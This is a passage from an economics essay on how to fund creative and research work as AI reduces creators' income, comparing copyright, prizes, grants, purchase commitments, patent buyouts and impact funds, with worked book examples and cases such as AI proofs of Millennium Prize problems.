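2. People choose how hard to study their own case, weighing the effort against their own benefit.
3. Studying also adds a little to the general knowledge that everyone shares. One person's share is too small to affect their own results, so nobody studies for that reason.
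4. The world changes, so general knowledge goes out of date unless people keep adding to it.
5. AI advises each person on their own case. The better the advice, the less they gain by studying.

The stock of general knowledge, X, is a measure of how precisely the community knows the general facts. Its value in the next period is

X(next) = 1 / (Σ² + 1 / (X + λ × I × e))

where e is each person's effort, I is the number of people who pool what they learn, λ is how much a unit of effort adds, and Σ² is how fast the world changes. Better AI advice lowers e, which lowers X. A lower X makes it less worthwhile to study anything, which lowers e again.

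This loop can shrink the stock to zero only if effort is very elastic. In the model, the elasticity would have to be above 4, meaning that a 1% fall in the reward for studying cuts effort by more than 4%. The threshold is 4 because, when the stock is already small, the effort needed to maintain it is proportional to the square of the stock, while the reward for studying is proportional to its square root. If a small stock falls to a quarter of its size, the effort needed to maintain it falls to a sixteenth and the reward halves. With an elasticity of 4, halving the reward also cuts effort to a sixteenth, which is just enough to maintain the stock. With an elasticity of 5, effort falls to a thirty-second and the stock keeps shrinking. With an elasticity of 3, effort falls only to an eighth and the stock recovers.

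When the elasticity is above 4 and the advice is moderately accurate, the stock of knowledge sustains itself only if it is large enough to begin with; otherwise it dwindles to nothing. Past some critical level of accuracy, even a large stock dwindles to nothing. Below 4, the stock does not collapse this way, but it settles at a lower level as the advice gets more accurate. In both cases people are best off with AI advice of limited accuracy, so Acemoglu and colleagues consider having a regulator make the advice less accurate. They also find that pooling human knowledge more effectively always helps.

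### Is the condition met?

Nobody has measured the elasticity, as *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) points out. The paper defines it as the response of effort to AI's accuracy, whereas the threshold of 4 applies to the response of effort to its reward, so any measurement would need to distinguish the two. Four is a high bar for a response to reward. Indian film producers' response to revenue was below 1, and although studying a case is very different from making a film, the collapse requires a response several times stronger.

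Kallel and El Louadi also argue that people may spend the time they save on harder problems, which could add more to shared knowledge than the easy ones did. They say the model's central mechanism would fail if this were common. Part of the decline on Stack Overflow may also come from people moving to private conversations, where they still reason through problems but the public can't see it.

Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that everyone in the model is alike, whereas real communities include experienced people who, like grandmothers, teach and correct others without expecting to gain from it. The model's equations support this objection, since any steady inflow of general knowledge keeps the stock from reaching zero. Acemoglu and colleagues get the same result when they let AI add to general knowledge, which they think is realistic where a computer can check the answer,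 as in formal proof. So mathematics, despite its discouraged young researchers, is one of the fields where the model gives the least reason to fear a collapse.

A steady inflow keeps the stock above zero, but the stock could still become much smaller than today's. If beginners stop learning now, there will be fewer experienced people in thirty years to play the grandmother.

Paying people to publish or teach what they learn would also provide a steady inflow in this model, because it gives them a reason to study that doesn't weaken as the stock shrinks. That seems much easier to do than deliberately making AI worse, which Kallel and El Louadi consider politically infeasible.

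### The case for replacing nothing

Some economists would conclude from this evidence that governments should leave creators' income alone. Peukert reads the research as showing that creative industries mostly gained from digitisation. Anti-piracy laws in France and Sweden raised sales for less than six months, whereas licensed services such as iTunes and Spotify won customers back. Cheaper tools also let far more people make things. According to an INSEAD Knowledge summary of Waldfogel's work on film, lower production costs and easier discovery of new films also counteracted the effect of piracy.

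AI cuts costs further, and if the cost falls far enough, the author in the earlier example still writes the book. A subsidy would then take money from taxpayers or AI users and give most of it to people who would have worked anyway. Industries also ask for protection whether or not it would lead to any new work, as the history of copyright extensions suggests.

I find this convincing for work whose cost falls about as fast as its income. 

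The argument is weaker where AI doesn't reduce the main cost of the work. A reporter may still need to spend three months reading court records, and a drug company still has to run its trials. Napster also differs from AI because it copied songs but didn't write any, so musicians competed only with one another for listeners' attention. AI can lower both the cost of making a song and the demand for human songs. Peukert doesn't recommend doing nothing about AI, partly because AI systems need new human work.

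A reasonable rule is to pay nothing until someone shows that creators' income has fallen further than their costs and that users will miss the work that disappears. The table applies the three questions to some examples. The answers are judgments, and several could change as AI improves.

| Work | Does output respond to pay? | Does AI supply the same thing? | Value beyond the product | Is there a case for payment? |
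|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock photos of common scenes | Probably | Mostly | Little | Weak |
| Reporting from a local court | Yes, someone has to be there | No | Scrutiny that also protects non-readers | Strong |
| Proofs of theorems | Through salaries | Increasingly | Trained people who understand them | For training and explanation |
| Rebuilding old games | Hardly | Yes | Enjoyment for the hobbyists | Weak |
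| Public answers to technical questions | Unclear | Often | Knowledge that others reuse | Worth a trial |

When it is unclear whether work needs payment, a funder can run a small trial before committing to a scheme. For example, it could offer payment to a randomly chosen half of a group of people who answer technical questions, then count how many useful answers each half publishes over the following year. If the two halves publish about the same number, the payment is not producing additional answers.

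## Choosing when to pay and who judges the value

A funder can pay for a work before or after it is made, and an official, a panel of experts or the people who use it could decide what it is worth. Economists treat these choices mainly as a question of who knows what a work will cost and how much people will value it, and when they find out.

If everyone knew each project's costs and benefits, exclusivity would be a poor way to pay creators. Gallini and Scotchmer (2002) start their review of the theory, *Intellectual Property*, from that case. A public sponsor would pick the projects with the largest benefit after costs, pay for them on delivery out of general revenue, and give the results away. They compare a monopoly price to a tax on a single market, which usually does more harm than raising the same money from a broad tax, though broad taxes do some harm too. In their view, exclusivity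 can be justified only if creators know something the sponsor doesn't. Wright (1983), in *The Economics of Invention Incentives*, was the first to model this formally, and found that rewards beat patents when the government's information is good enough.

### Ten ideas for a book

The book example from the first section shows how good is good enough. Readers and money are again in thousands, and the price of a copy is in single dollars. Ten authors each have an idea for a book that would cost 40 to write. One of the books would have 20 readers if it were free, and is worth 200 to them. The other nine would have 4 readers each, and each book is worth 8 to its readers. Each author knows which kind of book she has, but the funder knows only that one in ten is good. The funder wants the largest gain, meaning the value to readers minus the cost of writing.

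With exclusivity, the good book's author expects to earn 100, so she writes it. The others expect to earn 4, so they don't write theirs. Readers lose 50 of the book's value because of the price, so the gain is 200 − 50 − 40 = 110, or 11 for each of the ten ideas.

Suppose instead that the funder pays a flat 40 for any finished book and gives it away. All ten authors write, and their books are worth 272 in total but cost 400, an average loss of 12.8 per idea. If the payment is smaller, nobody writes.

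Suppose the funder pays $2.10 per reader. The good author would earn $42 and so writes, while the others would earn only $8.40 each and so don't. The gain is $160, or $16 per idea, which is the most these ten ideas could yield. Any rate from $2 to just under $10 has the same effect, so the funder can be quite wrong about costs and audiences. But it has to count readers honestly, which is hard when a fake reader costs almost nothing.

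### Judging before or after

Many funders use a panel instead. Suppose the panel judges each proposal correctly 80% of the time, and the funder gives a grant of 40 to every idea the panel approves. The average gain is then about 7. The panel usually approves the good book, but it also approves 1.8 of the nine weak ones on average, and each of those loses 32. The panel would have to be right about 89% of the time to beat exclusivity.

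The same panel does much better if it judges finished books. If the funder offers a prize of 51 for each book the panel approves, the good author has an 80% chance of winning, so she can expect 40.8 and writes. A weak author has a 20% chance, expects 10.2, and does not write.

| Way of paying | Books written | Average gain per idea |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusivity | The good one | 11 |
| Flat reward of 40 | All ten | −12.8 |
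| $2.10 per reader | The good one | 16 |
| Grant of 40, panel right 80% of the time | Usually the good one, plus about two weak ones | 7 |
| Prize of 51, same panel | The good one | 16 |

The prize works better because authors risk their own money, so those who expect their books to fail don't write them. But a good author goes unpaid while she writes, and has a one-in-five chance of getting nothing at the end. If she has no savings or dislikes those odds, she won't write the book.

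Paying afterwards also sorts authors only if they know whether their own books are good. Landes and Posner thought publishers couldn't tell hits from flops in advance. If authors can't either, paying afterwards only moves the risk onto them, and they are the least able to bear it.

### What keeps a grant honest

Another problem with grants is that the money goes out before anyone can see the work. Gallini and Scotchmer point to the US National Institutes of Health, which pays medical researchers in advance and doesn't withhold funds if they deliver nothing. They think researchers deliver mainly because they will want another grant, and future grants depend on past success. A grant therefore works rather like a prize for people who expect to apply again, but it gives much less incentive to someone who plans to write one book.

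Gallini and Scotchmer describe a rule for funders who can see what a project costs. The funder promises to repay exactly that cost and asks the researcher whether the project is worth doing. The researcher makes no profit either way, so they have no reason to lie. But they also have no reason to do the work well, so the funder has to be able to check the effort or the result.

Maurer and Scotchmer (2003), in *Procuring Knowledge*, doubt that funders can see costs. Receipts may include unnecessary spending, such as a trip to a conference chosen for its location, and a laboratory or a writer's study usually serves several projects, so its cost is hard to assign to any one of them. Funders also have to account for the cost of failures. Maurer and Scotchmer cite the American drug industry's estimate that fewer than one in five development efforts leads to a successful drug. A funder that rewards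 only successes therefore has to pay at least five times the average cost of an effort. The prize for the good book had to be 51 instead of 40 for the same reason.

### A choice between a reward and exclusivity

A funder can offer rewards without abolishing copyright or patents. Shavell and van Ypersele (2001), in *Rewards versus Intellectual Property Rights*, studied a scheme in which each innovator chooses one or the other. In their model the innovator knows how much demand there will be before investing, and the government knows only how likely each level of demand is. They prove that offering the choice can always be made better than exclusivity alone, however little the government knows. The argument takes four steps:

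1. Under exclusivity, each innovator expects some profit. The government works out the lowest profit that any of them could expect, and offers a reward slightly above it.
2. Only the innovators near the bottom accept. They gain almost nothing by accepting, so they invest about as much as before.
3. Their innovations become free to everyone, and the deadweight loss on them disappears.
4. All the others keep their exclusive rights and behave exactly as before.

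Some innovations have become cheaper and nothing has got worse. The best reward is higher than this starting point, because a somewhat larger reward moves more innovations into the public domain.

Setting aside the nine weak books, suppose half of all books would have 20 readers and half would have 14, and each still costs 40 to produce. A 14-reader book earns 49 under copyright, and its price shuts out readers who would have gained 24.5 in total. If authors can choose a reward of 50 instead, those with 14-reader books take it and the rest keep their copyright. The average gain per book rises from about 72 to 84.

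Forcing everyone to take the 50 would do even better in this example (109), since the writers of the bigger books would still write them, but only because every book costs the same to write. In Shavell and van Ypersele's model, innovators can invest more to raise their chance of success, and one fixed sum may be too little to encourage enough investment in the most valuable innovations. They find that a compulsory reward can be better or worse than letting innovators choose.

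The size of the advantage is less certain than its direction. In the draft of their paper, Shavell and van Ypersele (1998) worked through an example in which total welfare was 321.51 under patents, 321.57 under a fixed reward and 321.62 when innovators could choose. The differences are tiny because they picked demand curves that are easy to compute with, and these leave almost no deadweight loss (about 0.5, against a total benefit of roughly 370). In the book example, which has straight-line demand, the deadweight loss is a quarter of the value. When Shavell and van Ypersele made every level of demand equally likely, total welfare was lower under the fixed reward (332.84) than under patents (334.04).

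### The weak books come back

The model also assumes that the government can screen out worthless innovations. Without screening, the nine weak books would qualify for the reward too. If any finished book can earn an optional reward of 50, the good author keeps her copyright, which pays 100, and the nine weak authors take the reward. The average result is a loss of 17.8, which is worse than the result under the mandatory flat reward.

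Gallini and Scotchmer object more generally that opportunists will exploit a subsidy unless it depends on some evidence of value. But a sponsor who has that evidence could pay prizes and drop exclusivity, so they see no case for combining the two.

Shavell and van Ypersele argue that the government can pay by quantity sold, since worthless things don't sell. They add that what the government knows years later, when it has the sales figures, should be compared with what the innovator knows before investing. If the government's later knowledge is as good, compulsory rewards beat exclusivity outright. Paying by quantity works for the ten books. An optional payment of $5.10 per reader earns the good author $102, just enough to persuade her to give up copyright, and still leaves the weak authors with $20.40.

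Gallini and Scotchmer's objection seems too strong for creative work, where the funder often has some evidence of value but not much. Keeping exclusivity available as an alternative to payment then protects creators whose work the funder underrates. Maurer and Scotchmer describe how John Hyatt invented celluloid in the 19th century to win a billiard-ball maker's prize for an ivory substitute, but patented it instead when he saw its many other uses. The French inventors of photography made the opposite choice in 1839, when they accepted state pensions for their process in an early patent buyout.

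### What AI changes in the sums

In the first section, AI substitutes reduced what each reader would pay by 8 dollars. With the same reduction here, the good book has 12 readers and is worth 72 dollars, while the nine weak books have no readers. Copyright would now earn the good author 36 dollars, so nobody writes anything and the gain from exclusivity is zero.

A reward of $3.40 per reader brings the good book back, for an average gain of 3.2. Before AI, the funder had to pay the author more than 100 to make her prefer the reward to her copyright. Now about 41 is enough, because her copyright is worth so little. Offering her the choice therefore costs much less now, when it is most useful.

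A cheaper fix is to let the author keep her copyright and pay an extra 5 to any author who publishes a book. She then earns 41 and writes, while a weak author would get only 5 for a book that costs 40, so he wouldn't write it. The average gain is smaller, at 1.4, because the price still turns some readers away, but the public pays only 5. Shavell and van Ypersele find that a reward on top of exclusivity beats exclusivity alone, and that letting authors choose between a reward and exclusivity beats both. Their model leaves out the cost of raising taxes, and including it makes a small top-up look better. The top-up fails if somebody can produce a book for less than 5, which AI makes quite likely.

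Grants don't become easier to justify. A weak book is now worth nothing, so approving one wastes the full 40, and the panel must judge correctly about 92% of the time to do better than paying nobody. So a grant programme isn't worthwhile just because copyright has stopped funding good work.

### Counting readers isn't enough

The per-reader payment has done well so far partly because the books differ in only one way, with more widely read books also having keener readers. Weyl and Tirole (2012), in *Market Power Screens Willingness-to-Pay*, drop that assumption. In their model, a new product has both a market size and a quality, meaning how much its users would pay, and the sponsor can't see either in advance. Their example is Netscape Navigator, a 1990s web browser that was widely used but sold cheaply because it added little to what rivals offered. A count of users would have ranked it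 above America Online, which had fewer customers but charged them much more.

Two more books each cost 40 to write. One is a puzzle book that 40 thousand people would glance at for free but nobody would pay more than a dollar for. The other is a surgical manual for a few readers, some of whom would pay up to $60.

| Book | Readers if free | Worth | Income from copyright | Reward at $2.10 per reader |
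|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good book | 20 | 200 | 100 | 42 |
| Weak book | 4 | 8 | 4 | 8.4 |
| Puzzle book | 40 | 20 | 10 | 84 |
| Surgical manual | 5 | 150 | 75 | 10.5 |

Copyright leads to the right decision in every case. The per-reader payment funds the puzzle book, which isn't worth its cost, but not the manual, which is. No flat rate can fix this, because any rate that pays enough for the manual pays twice as much for the puzzle book. If three of the ten ideas were puzzle books instead of weak ones, paying by readers would yield an average gain of 10, compared with the usual 11 under exclusivity.

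Charging a small price lets the funder pay by copies sold. If every copy costs a dollar, nobody takes the puzzle book, the good book still has 19 readers, and only 0.5 of its value to readers is lost. To get the manual written as well, the funder would need to offer a reward that rises with both the price people pay and the number of copies.

Weyl and Tirole prove that, in their model, the best price is always below the full monopoly price, because the last increase to that level barely improves the sorting and still turns buyers away. Under a mild condition the best price is also above zero, because a small price turns away only people who barely wanted the product. A higher price makes sense when creators respond strongly to rewards, and when works with similar sales value differ a lot in what people would pay for each copy. A funder could try to measure both. Indian film producers responded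 weakly to lost revenue, which would favour a fairly low price.

Weyl and Tirole think prizes suit medicines better than software, because clinical trials show what a medicine does for each patient, while nobody knows what a program is worth until people buy it. Novels and songs are more like software. Music subscriptions make the problem worse because listeners pay the same for a song they love and one they leave on in the background. A fund that pays by plays would therefore pay the same amount for each play of either song.

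### Who gets to decide

John Stuart Mill, the 19th-century philosopher and economist, had another reason for preferring patents to state rewards. He wrote that a patent "leaves nothing to anyone's discretion" and pays more the more useful the invention turns out to be. The patent system was under dispute at the time. According to Shavell and van Ypersele, *The Economist* campaigned for rewards, and the Netherlands repealed its patent law in 1869. Mill thought that if rewards replaced patents, the best form would be a small temporary tax on everyone who used the invention, which is close to a modern levy.

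Jeremy Bentham made a similar complaint in *The Rationale of Reward* about a grant of £3,000 that Parliament gave a physician for a yellow dye. He argued that the inventor lost if the grant was less than a patent would have earned, and that the public lost if it was more. His argument leaves out the people who would have bought the dye at a lower price. In the book example, an author who gets 42 for a free book loses 58 compared with copyright, but readers gain 150.

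Exclusivity still leaves some discretion to courts, which decide whether a patent is valid and who has infringed it, but only in the cases that people bring. Gallini and Scotchmer note that a prize fund has to value every entry, which would become very expensive if AI led to thousands of them. Exclusivity also doesn't always use what creators know. In another of Gallini and Scotchmer's examples, one firm could develop a product cheaply but expects little demand, while a second firm knows the demand exists but has high costs. Neither goes ahead, although the project would be worth doing if they pooled what they know. Prizes and simple auctions have the same problem.

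Spulber (2014), in *Prices versus Prizes*, rejects the deadweight-loss argument for prizes because prices in the market for inventions guide people in choosing what to invent. This is a fair warning about any scheme that replaces prices wholesale, but it has less force where prices no longer reflect value. A reader who gets a book's contents from a chatbot may value them highly without adding to the author's sales. A court report also protects people who never read it, so neither sales nor reader counts measure its full value, and somebody has to judge it.

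To tell when judgment will work, Maurer and Scotchmer distinguish needs a funder can name in advance from ideas that exist only in one person's head. A funder can ask for a reporter at every session of a local court and say what counts as meeting that need. But nobody could have announced a prize for a particular novel before its author thought of it. For work like that, the funder does better to let readers decide what it is worth, or to let a jury pick the best of what arrives.

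A jury's opinion is hard to enforce in court, so creators may fear that the sponsor will declare every entry unworthy and keep the money. Maurer and Scotchmer point out that a sponsor can remove this fear by promising to award the prize whatever the quality of the entries. The sponsor then has no reason to choose anyone but the best entrant. The drawback is duplicated effort, since several people do the work and only one is paid.

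### The six schemes compared

The last column of this table is the most directly relevant to how much new work people make. A scheme that pays creators the same whether or not they make anything else can still help by giving them time, but it gives them no extra reason to use that time for another work.

| Scheme | When it pays | Who judges the value | Who bears the risk of failure | Does a further work earn the creator more? |
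|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusivity, for comparison | After, as copies sell | Buyers | Creator or publisher | Yes, if it sells |
| Prize | After delivery | Sponsor, jury or a test set in advance | Creator | Yes, if it wins |
| Grant | Before the work | Panel reading a proposal | Funder | Only by helping the next application |
| Patronage | Usually while the work goes on | Each supporter | Supporters at first, then the creator if they leave | Indirectly, by keeping or attracting supporters |
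| Collective licence or levy | After use | Users, through counts of use | Creator | Yes, if people use it |
| Data dividend | At intervals | Nobody if shares are equal, otherwise whoever measures contributions | Creator | No if equal, yes if scaled to contribution |
| Income floor | Regularly, whatever happens | Nobody | Mostly the public, which covers living costs | No, though the creator can keep what it earns elsewhere |

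## Offering prizes and purchase commitments

People who compete for a prize bear the risk of failure, so the sponsor has to persuade them that the work is worth starting. Suppose a foundation decides to offer a prize for free software that accurately transcribes recordings of court hearings, in a language with too few speakers to interest any company. Offering the prize takes six steps.

### Setting up a prize

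The first step is to define the target by what the result must do and leave the method open. The foundation might ask for fewer than five errors per hundred words. In 1856 the Royal Agricultural Society of England, a farming association, offered £500 for a steam machine that would turn over the soil efficiently and be cheaper to use than a plough or spade. Inventors could choose how the machine worked.

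Second, the prize should be large enough to cover failed attempts. If an attempt costs a team $200,000 and succeeds one time in four, the team needs a prize of at least $800,000 to break even on average. If a rival would finish first in half of the cases where the team succeeds, it needs $1.6 million. The prize can be smaller if winning brings in other income. *Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2011) found that the Royal Agricultural Society of England's cash awards covered only about a third of the price of one of the winner's machines. Inventors entered anyway, because the Society's approval was good advertising.

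Third, the foundation should write the test before anyone starts work, and budget for running it. It could keep a set of recordings secret and have an outside laboratory count the errors. The Society tested reapers on a working farm at harvest time, and its engineer built an instrument to measure how hard a horse had to pull each plough. From 1847 it kept the public out of the trials until the judges had finished, which made cheating harder. It also charged non-members an entry fee, which it refunded if the invention was new, even if the machine didn't work. By 1878 the trials cost about £2,000 a year, and expense was a major reason the Society later cut them back.

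Fourth, a prize needs rules that bind the sponsor. In 1714 the British government offered up to £20,000 for a way to find longitude at sea, with the amount depending on accuracy. The method also had to be "practicable and useful", which was open to interpretation. John Harrison, a clockmaker, solved the problem in the 1750s with a very accurate timekeeper. The officials in charge wondered whether its first good result at sea was luck, and in 1765 Parliament added new conditions, including proof that other people could make the device. Harrison waited until 1773 for a payment that still fell short of the full prize. A sponsor can avoid this by depositing the money with a third party, committing not to change the rules and letting an outside arbiter settle disputes.

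Fifth, the sponsor has to decide what happens to the rights. Burstein and Murray point out in *Innovation prizes in practice and theory* that economists usually model a prize as payment for giving an invention to the public, while real prizes are mostly a fixed sum for solving a known problem. The Royal Agricultural Society let winners keep their patents, so it could pay them little. The foundation wants free software, so the winner has to publish the code, and the prize has to cover the whole cost.

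Sixth, a sponsor should pay promptly and say in advance what happens if no entry passes. The Society's judges withheld a gold medal at Liverpool in 1877 for a machine that binds sheaves of corn, because no entry worked well enough. They kept the contest open and gave the medal the next year to an improved machine from the American manufacturer Cyrus McCormick. But at 5% interest, a prize paid two years late is worth about 9% less to the winner.

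### What the farm shows achieved

The Royal Agricultural Society's shows provide the best historical evidence that prizes bring about new inventions. Brunt and colleagues collected the records of 15,032 entries and 1,986 awards between 1839 and 1939 and matched them with British patents. About a fifth of the entries had patents. Inventors applied for patents most often in the year of the show, roughly a year after the Society announced its prizes.

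Between 1856 and 1872, the Society rotated its trials among three groups of machines in an order fixed in advance: machines for preparing the soil, for growing and harvesting crops, and for processing crops into food and fodder. Invention is unlikely to have followed the same three-year cycle, so the Society was probably not just offering prizes in fields that were already advancing quickly. That would have made the prizes look effective even if they did nothing. In those years, cash prizes and gold medals were associated with more entries and more patents in the fields concerned, and the effects were larger than in the period as a whole.

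A prize could also draw inventors away from other useful work. Brunt and colleagues found no significant tendency for inventors to switch fields when the Society announced a prize, and agricultural inventors who never entered also patented more. In their working paper, they concluded that switching could not explain the increase in patents, but in the published version, *Inducement prizes and innovation* (2012), they attributed part of it to switching. Some inventors may also have timed their patent applications to match the show, which would overstate the prize's effect that year.

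Medals mattered more to entrants than money. The Society announced only 16 gold medals in a century and awarded 13, but they attracted more entrants than any other award. Kudymowa, Tsai and Hird (2022), in a review for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, also conclude that prestige is a stronger incentive than cash, although they found little empirical evidence on prizes overall. This is less encouraging for creators who have lost income to AI. A medal was valuable to a plough maker because farmers then bought the plough, but a creator whose customers have switched to AI would gain the honour without the sales to fund their next work.

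Prizes have also gone badly. Khan (2014), in *Inventing in the Shadow of the Patent System*, compared 19th-century prize winners with patent holders and found that the winners typically came from wealthier and higher-status groups. The awards were largely unpredictable and had no connection with an invention's commercial success. Inventors have little reason to work towards a prize if they can't predict what the jury will reward. The Society of Arts in London, the subject of Khan's *Prestige and Profit* (2017), gave out several thousand prizes but at first refused them to patented inventions, so inventors with something valuable had good reason to patent it instead.

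The Royal Agricultural Society probably did better because it measured performance and also let people hold a patent. Established manufacturers complained about newcomers, and in 1855 some objected that the prizes were an "undue stimulus to competition". These complaints suggest the contests were fairly open.

### Work that no test can describe

The foundation wants a transcript with few errors, and it can count the errors. A prize works well when the funder wants the result and can measure it. A computer can check a rebuilt old video game against the original, but few people would gain much from the rebuilt version.

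A novel fails the first condition because no test could settle whether an entry qualifies as, say, "a moving novel about a family". If the sponsor judged entries by something measurable, such as length, sales or reader ratings, entrants would write to score well on that measure. A jury can pick the best of the novels submitted, but this gives most writers very little reason to write. A £50,000 prize for the best of 150 novels is worth about £330 to the average entrant, who may have spent two years on the book. The prize may still help readers find good novels, and it gives the winner time to write another.

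In open-ended science, the sponsor often doesn't know what to ask for. The Royal Agricultural Society partly dealt with this by letting its judges give extra awards to inventions nobody had expected. McCormick's reaper won a gold medal this way in 1851, and the Society then offered a series of prizes for improving on it. An unexpected award can't motivate the work that wins it, but a record of such awards may encourage people with unusual ideas. Still, open-ended research usually needs money in advance, which prizes don't provide.

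### Promising to buy

In an advance market commitment, a sponsor promises to top up the price of a product that doesn't yet exist or isn't yet available to the people who need it. The sponsor pays only for units that someone buys, so it pays nothing for a product that passes every test but nobody wants.

Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2022), in *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines*, describe these commitments as a solution to a hold-up problem. Once a company has spent heavily on a vaccine and a factory, a buyer for a poor country can push the price down to little more than the cost of making a dose, because the company will still sell at that price. A company that foresees this won't build the factory. A binding promise about the price, made before the company invests, solves the problem.

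Donors tested purchase commitments with vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. They pledged $1.5 billion, and manufacturers who signed up agreed to supply poor countries for ten years at no more than $3.50 a dose. Donors added another $3.50 to early doses, for a total of $7, and their pledge was large enough to do this for about 430 million doses. Snyder, Begor and Berndt (2011), in *Economic Perspectives On The Advance Market Commitment For Pneumococcal Vaccines*, describe the deal as a premium on early doses in return for a long-term supply at more sustainable prices.

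*Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) reports that, ten years later, companies had developed three vaccines and more than 150 million children had received one, saving an estimated 700,000 lives. The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières argued that the donors had paid too much. GlaxoSmithKline and Pfizer, which supplied the first two vaccines, were already developing them for rich countries, where they could expect large profits, so the premium can't have been necessary to persuade them to do that research.

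The dispute is about what would have happened without the commitment. The companies might have supplied poor countries anyway, but later or in smaller amounts. If only a fifth of the 700,000 lives saved depended on the commitment, the $1.5 billion premium cost about $10,700 per life, which is very cheap compared with most health spending in rich countries. The donors could still have overpaid, if the companies would have accepted $5 for the early doses. The number of lives saved is therefore not enough to show that the price was right.

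Kremer and colleagues find that the best design for a purchase commitment depends heavily on how far along the product's development is. Early on, the premium has to pay for research that may fail. For a nearly finished product, the sponsor mainly needs to get factories built, so it should tie the money to how much the company can supply.

Purchase commitments can also work for books. Copyright no longer funds the good book from earlier sections once AI has cut its potential readers to 12,000. A sponsor could promise the author $2.70 for each copy sold, provided the price is $1. The author would sell 11,000 copies, earning $11,000 from readers and $29,700 from the sponsor. The total of $40,700 just covers the $40,000 the book costs to write.

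### Letting bidders reveal the value

The sponsor in that example knew how many readers the book would have. In 1998 the economist Michael Kremer proposed a way to pay for inventions when the sponsor doesn't know what they are worth. The sponsor holds an auction for the patent and uses the bids to set its own offer:

1. An inventor with a finished invention puts the patent up for auction, and companies submit sealed bids.
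2. The sponsor offers the inventor the value that the bids reveal, plus a fixed markup, because the invention is worth more to the public than its owner can earn from it. The inventor can refuse.
3. If the inventor accepts, the sponsor usually buys the patent and lets everyone use the invention for free.
4. In a few cases, chosen at random, the highest bidder gets the patent instead.

If the sponsor always bought the patent, companies could bid any amount without having to pay, so their bids would be no guide to its value. The random sales give a company a one-in-ten chance of having to pay, and so a good reason to work out what the patent is worth.

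The same auction could buy copyrights. Suppose the author has written the book above, and bidders correctly value its copyright at $36,000. With a markup of 20%, the sponsor pays her $43,200 nine times out of ten, and a bidder pays her $36,000 the other time. On average she receives about $42,500, which covers the cost of writing. Readers lose some of the book's value only in the one case in ten where a bidder owns the copyright.

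Collusion is the main danger, because the author could ask a friend to bid $100,000. Nine times out of ten, the sponsor would then pay her $120,000. The other time, the friend would pay her $100,000 and she could secretly return it. Basing the offer on the third-highest bid would make collusion harder, because she would need three friends. An auction also needs several well-informed bidders, and few companies would study a single unknown song closely enough to bid on it. So buyouts make most sense for a small number of valuable works and inventions, such as drugs.

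Bids also leave out the value people get from a book through an AI chatbot, so the markup would have to rise, and the auction can't show by how much.

### Paying for measured benefit

A sponsor can also base the reward on how much good an invention turns out to do. The best-known proposal is the Health Impact Fund, which the philosopher Thomas Pogge and the economist Aidan Hollis put forward in 2008. A drug company could register a new medicine with the fund and sell it everywhere at about the cost of making it. For ten years, the company would receive a share of a fixed annual pool in proportion to the health gains from its medicine.

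Suppose the fund pays out $6 billion a year, and the registered medicines together give patients 2 million extra years of healthy life. The fund then pays $3,000 for each healthy year, so a medicine responsible for 100,000 of them earns $300 million. If more medicines join and the total rises to 3 million, the rate falls to $2,000, and the sponsor still pays $6 billion. Companies can sell new medicines at patent prices instead of registering them, so they have more reason to register when the rate is high.

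The fund's weak point is measuring how much each medicine helps. It has to compare the medicine with whatever patients would have taken otherwise, and medicines often do less in ordinary use than in trials. Companies would also have a strong incentive to overstate the benefit. No government has yet financed the fund at this scale, so there are no results to judge it by.

This approach could help with compounds that AI finds and nobody can patent. A fund could reward whoever pays for the trials, regardless of who or what discovered the compound. It is less promising for songs and novels, because there is no agreed measure of how much good they do, and counting plays or readers has the faults described in the previous section.

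### When a machine can win

Since 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute, an American foundation, has offered $1 million for solving each of seven mathematics problems. One is whether the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down. In September 2026 an unreleased OpenAI system proved that they can. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem at the same time and found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports that the computing cost millions of dollars. OpenAI said it didn't intend to claim the prize.

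So the $1 million did not pay for this proof, but the Institute's list of problems affected what OpenAI worked on. After hearing a rumour that two of them had been solved, the company set its system to work on all six that were still open. As with the farm machines, choosing a target and making it prestigious seems to have mattered more than the cash.

The Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge and Claude proved two months later, is also on the list. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022) requires a refereed publication, at least two years of scrutiny after that, and general acceptance by mathematicians. Even if a journal published the proof this month, the Institute could not pay before December 2028. The prize is open to "any person" apart from a few insiders, and no rule covers machines. Forshaw's *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean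 for mathematics* (2026) reports that Martin Bridson, the Institute's president, said the rules came from "a pre-AI era" and that the Institute hadn't decided whether to award the prize.

The Institute has so far kept its rules. In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), it said that the principles behind the rules concern both correctness and "the broad acceptance that flows from understanding", and that it still sees value in unhurried evaluation. Until recently, a sponsor could treat a proof as evidence of understanding, because nobody could write one without understanding it. Now a computer can confirm that a proof is correct before anyone understands why it works. If the Institute paid for correctness alone, it would be paying for something AI companies already produce for their own reasons.

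Credit is also harder to assign. The rules let the Institute share a prize with the people whose earlier insights a solution depends on, or withhold it if the Institute can't settle who deserves it. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa worked on the Navier–Stokes problem in the years before OpenAI's proof, according to Scientific American. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had spent nearly a year on closely related problems with Alpöge, using AI tools from both OpenAI and Anthropic. He said OpenAI started only after receiving information about their work, and he asked whether it had trained its model on their sessions. OpenAI said that its researchers and agents never saw the work before its release, but that it couldn't rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. Contest organizers should expect such disputes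 when entrants use a possible rival's AI, and should ask entrants to keep dated records.

Some mathematicians object to more than the handling of credit. A week after the Navier–Stokes proof, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed a declaration about a "severe misalignment" between the technology industry and their field (Howlett, 2026, *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*).

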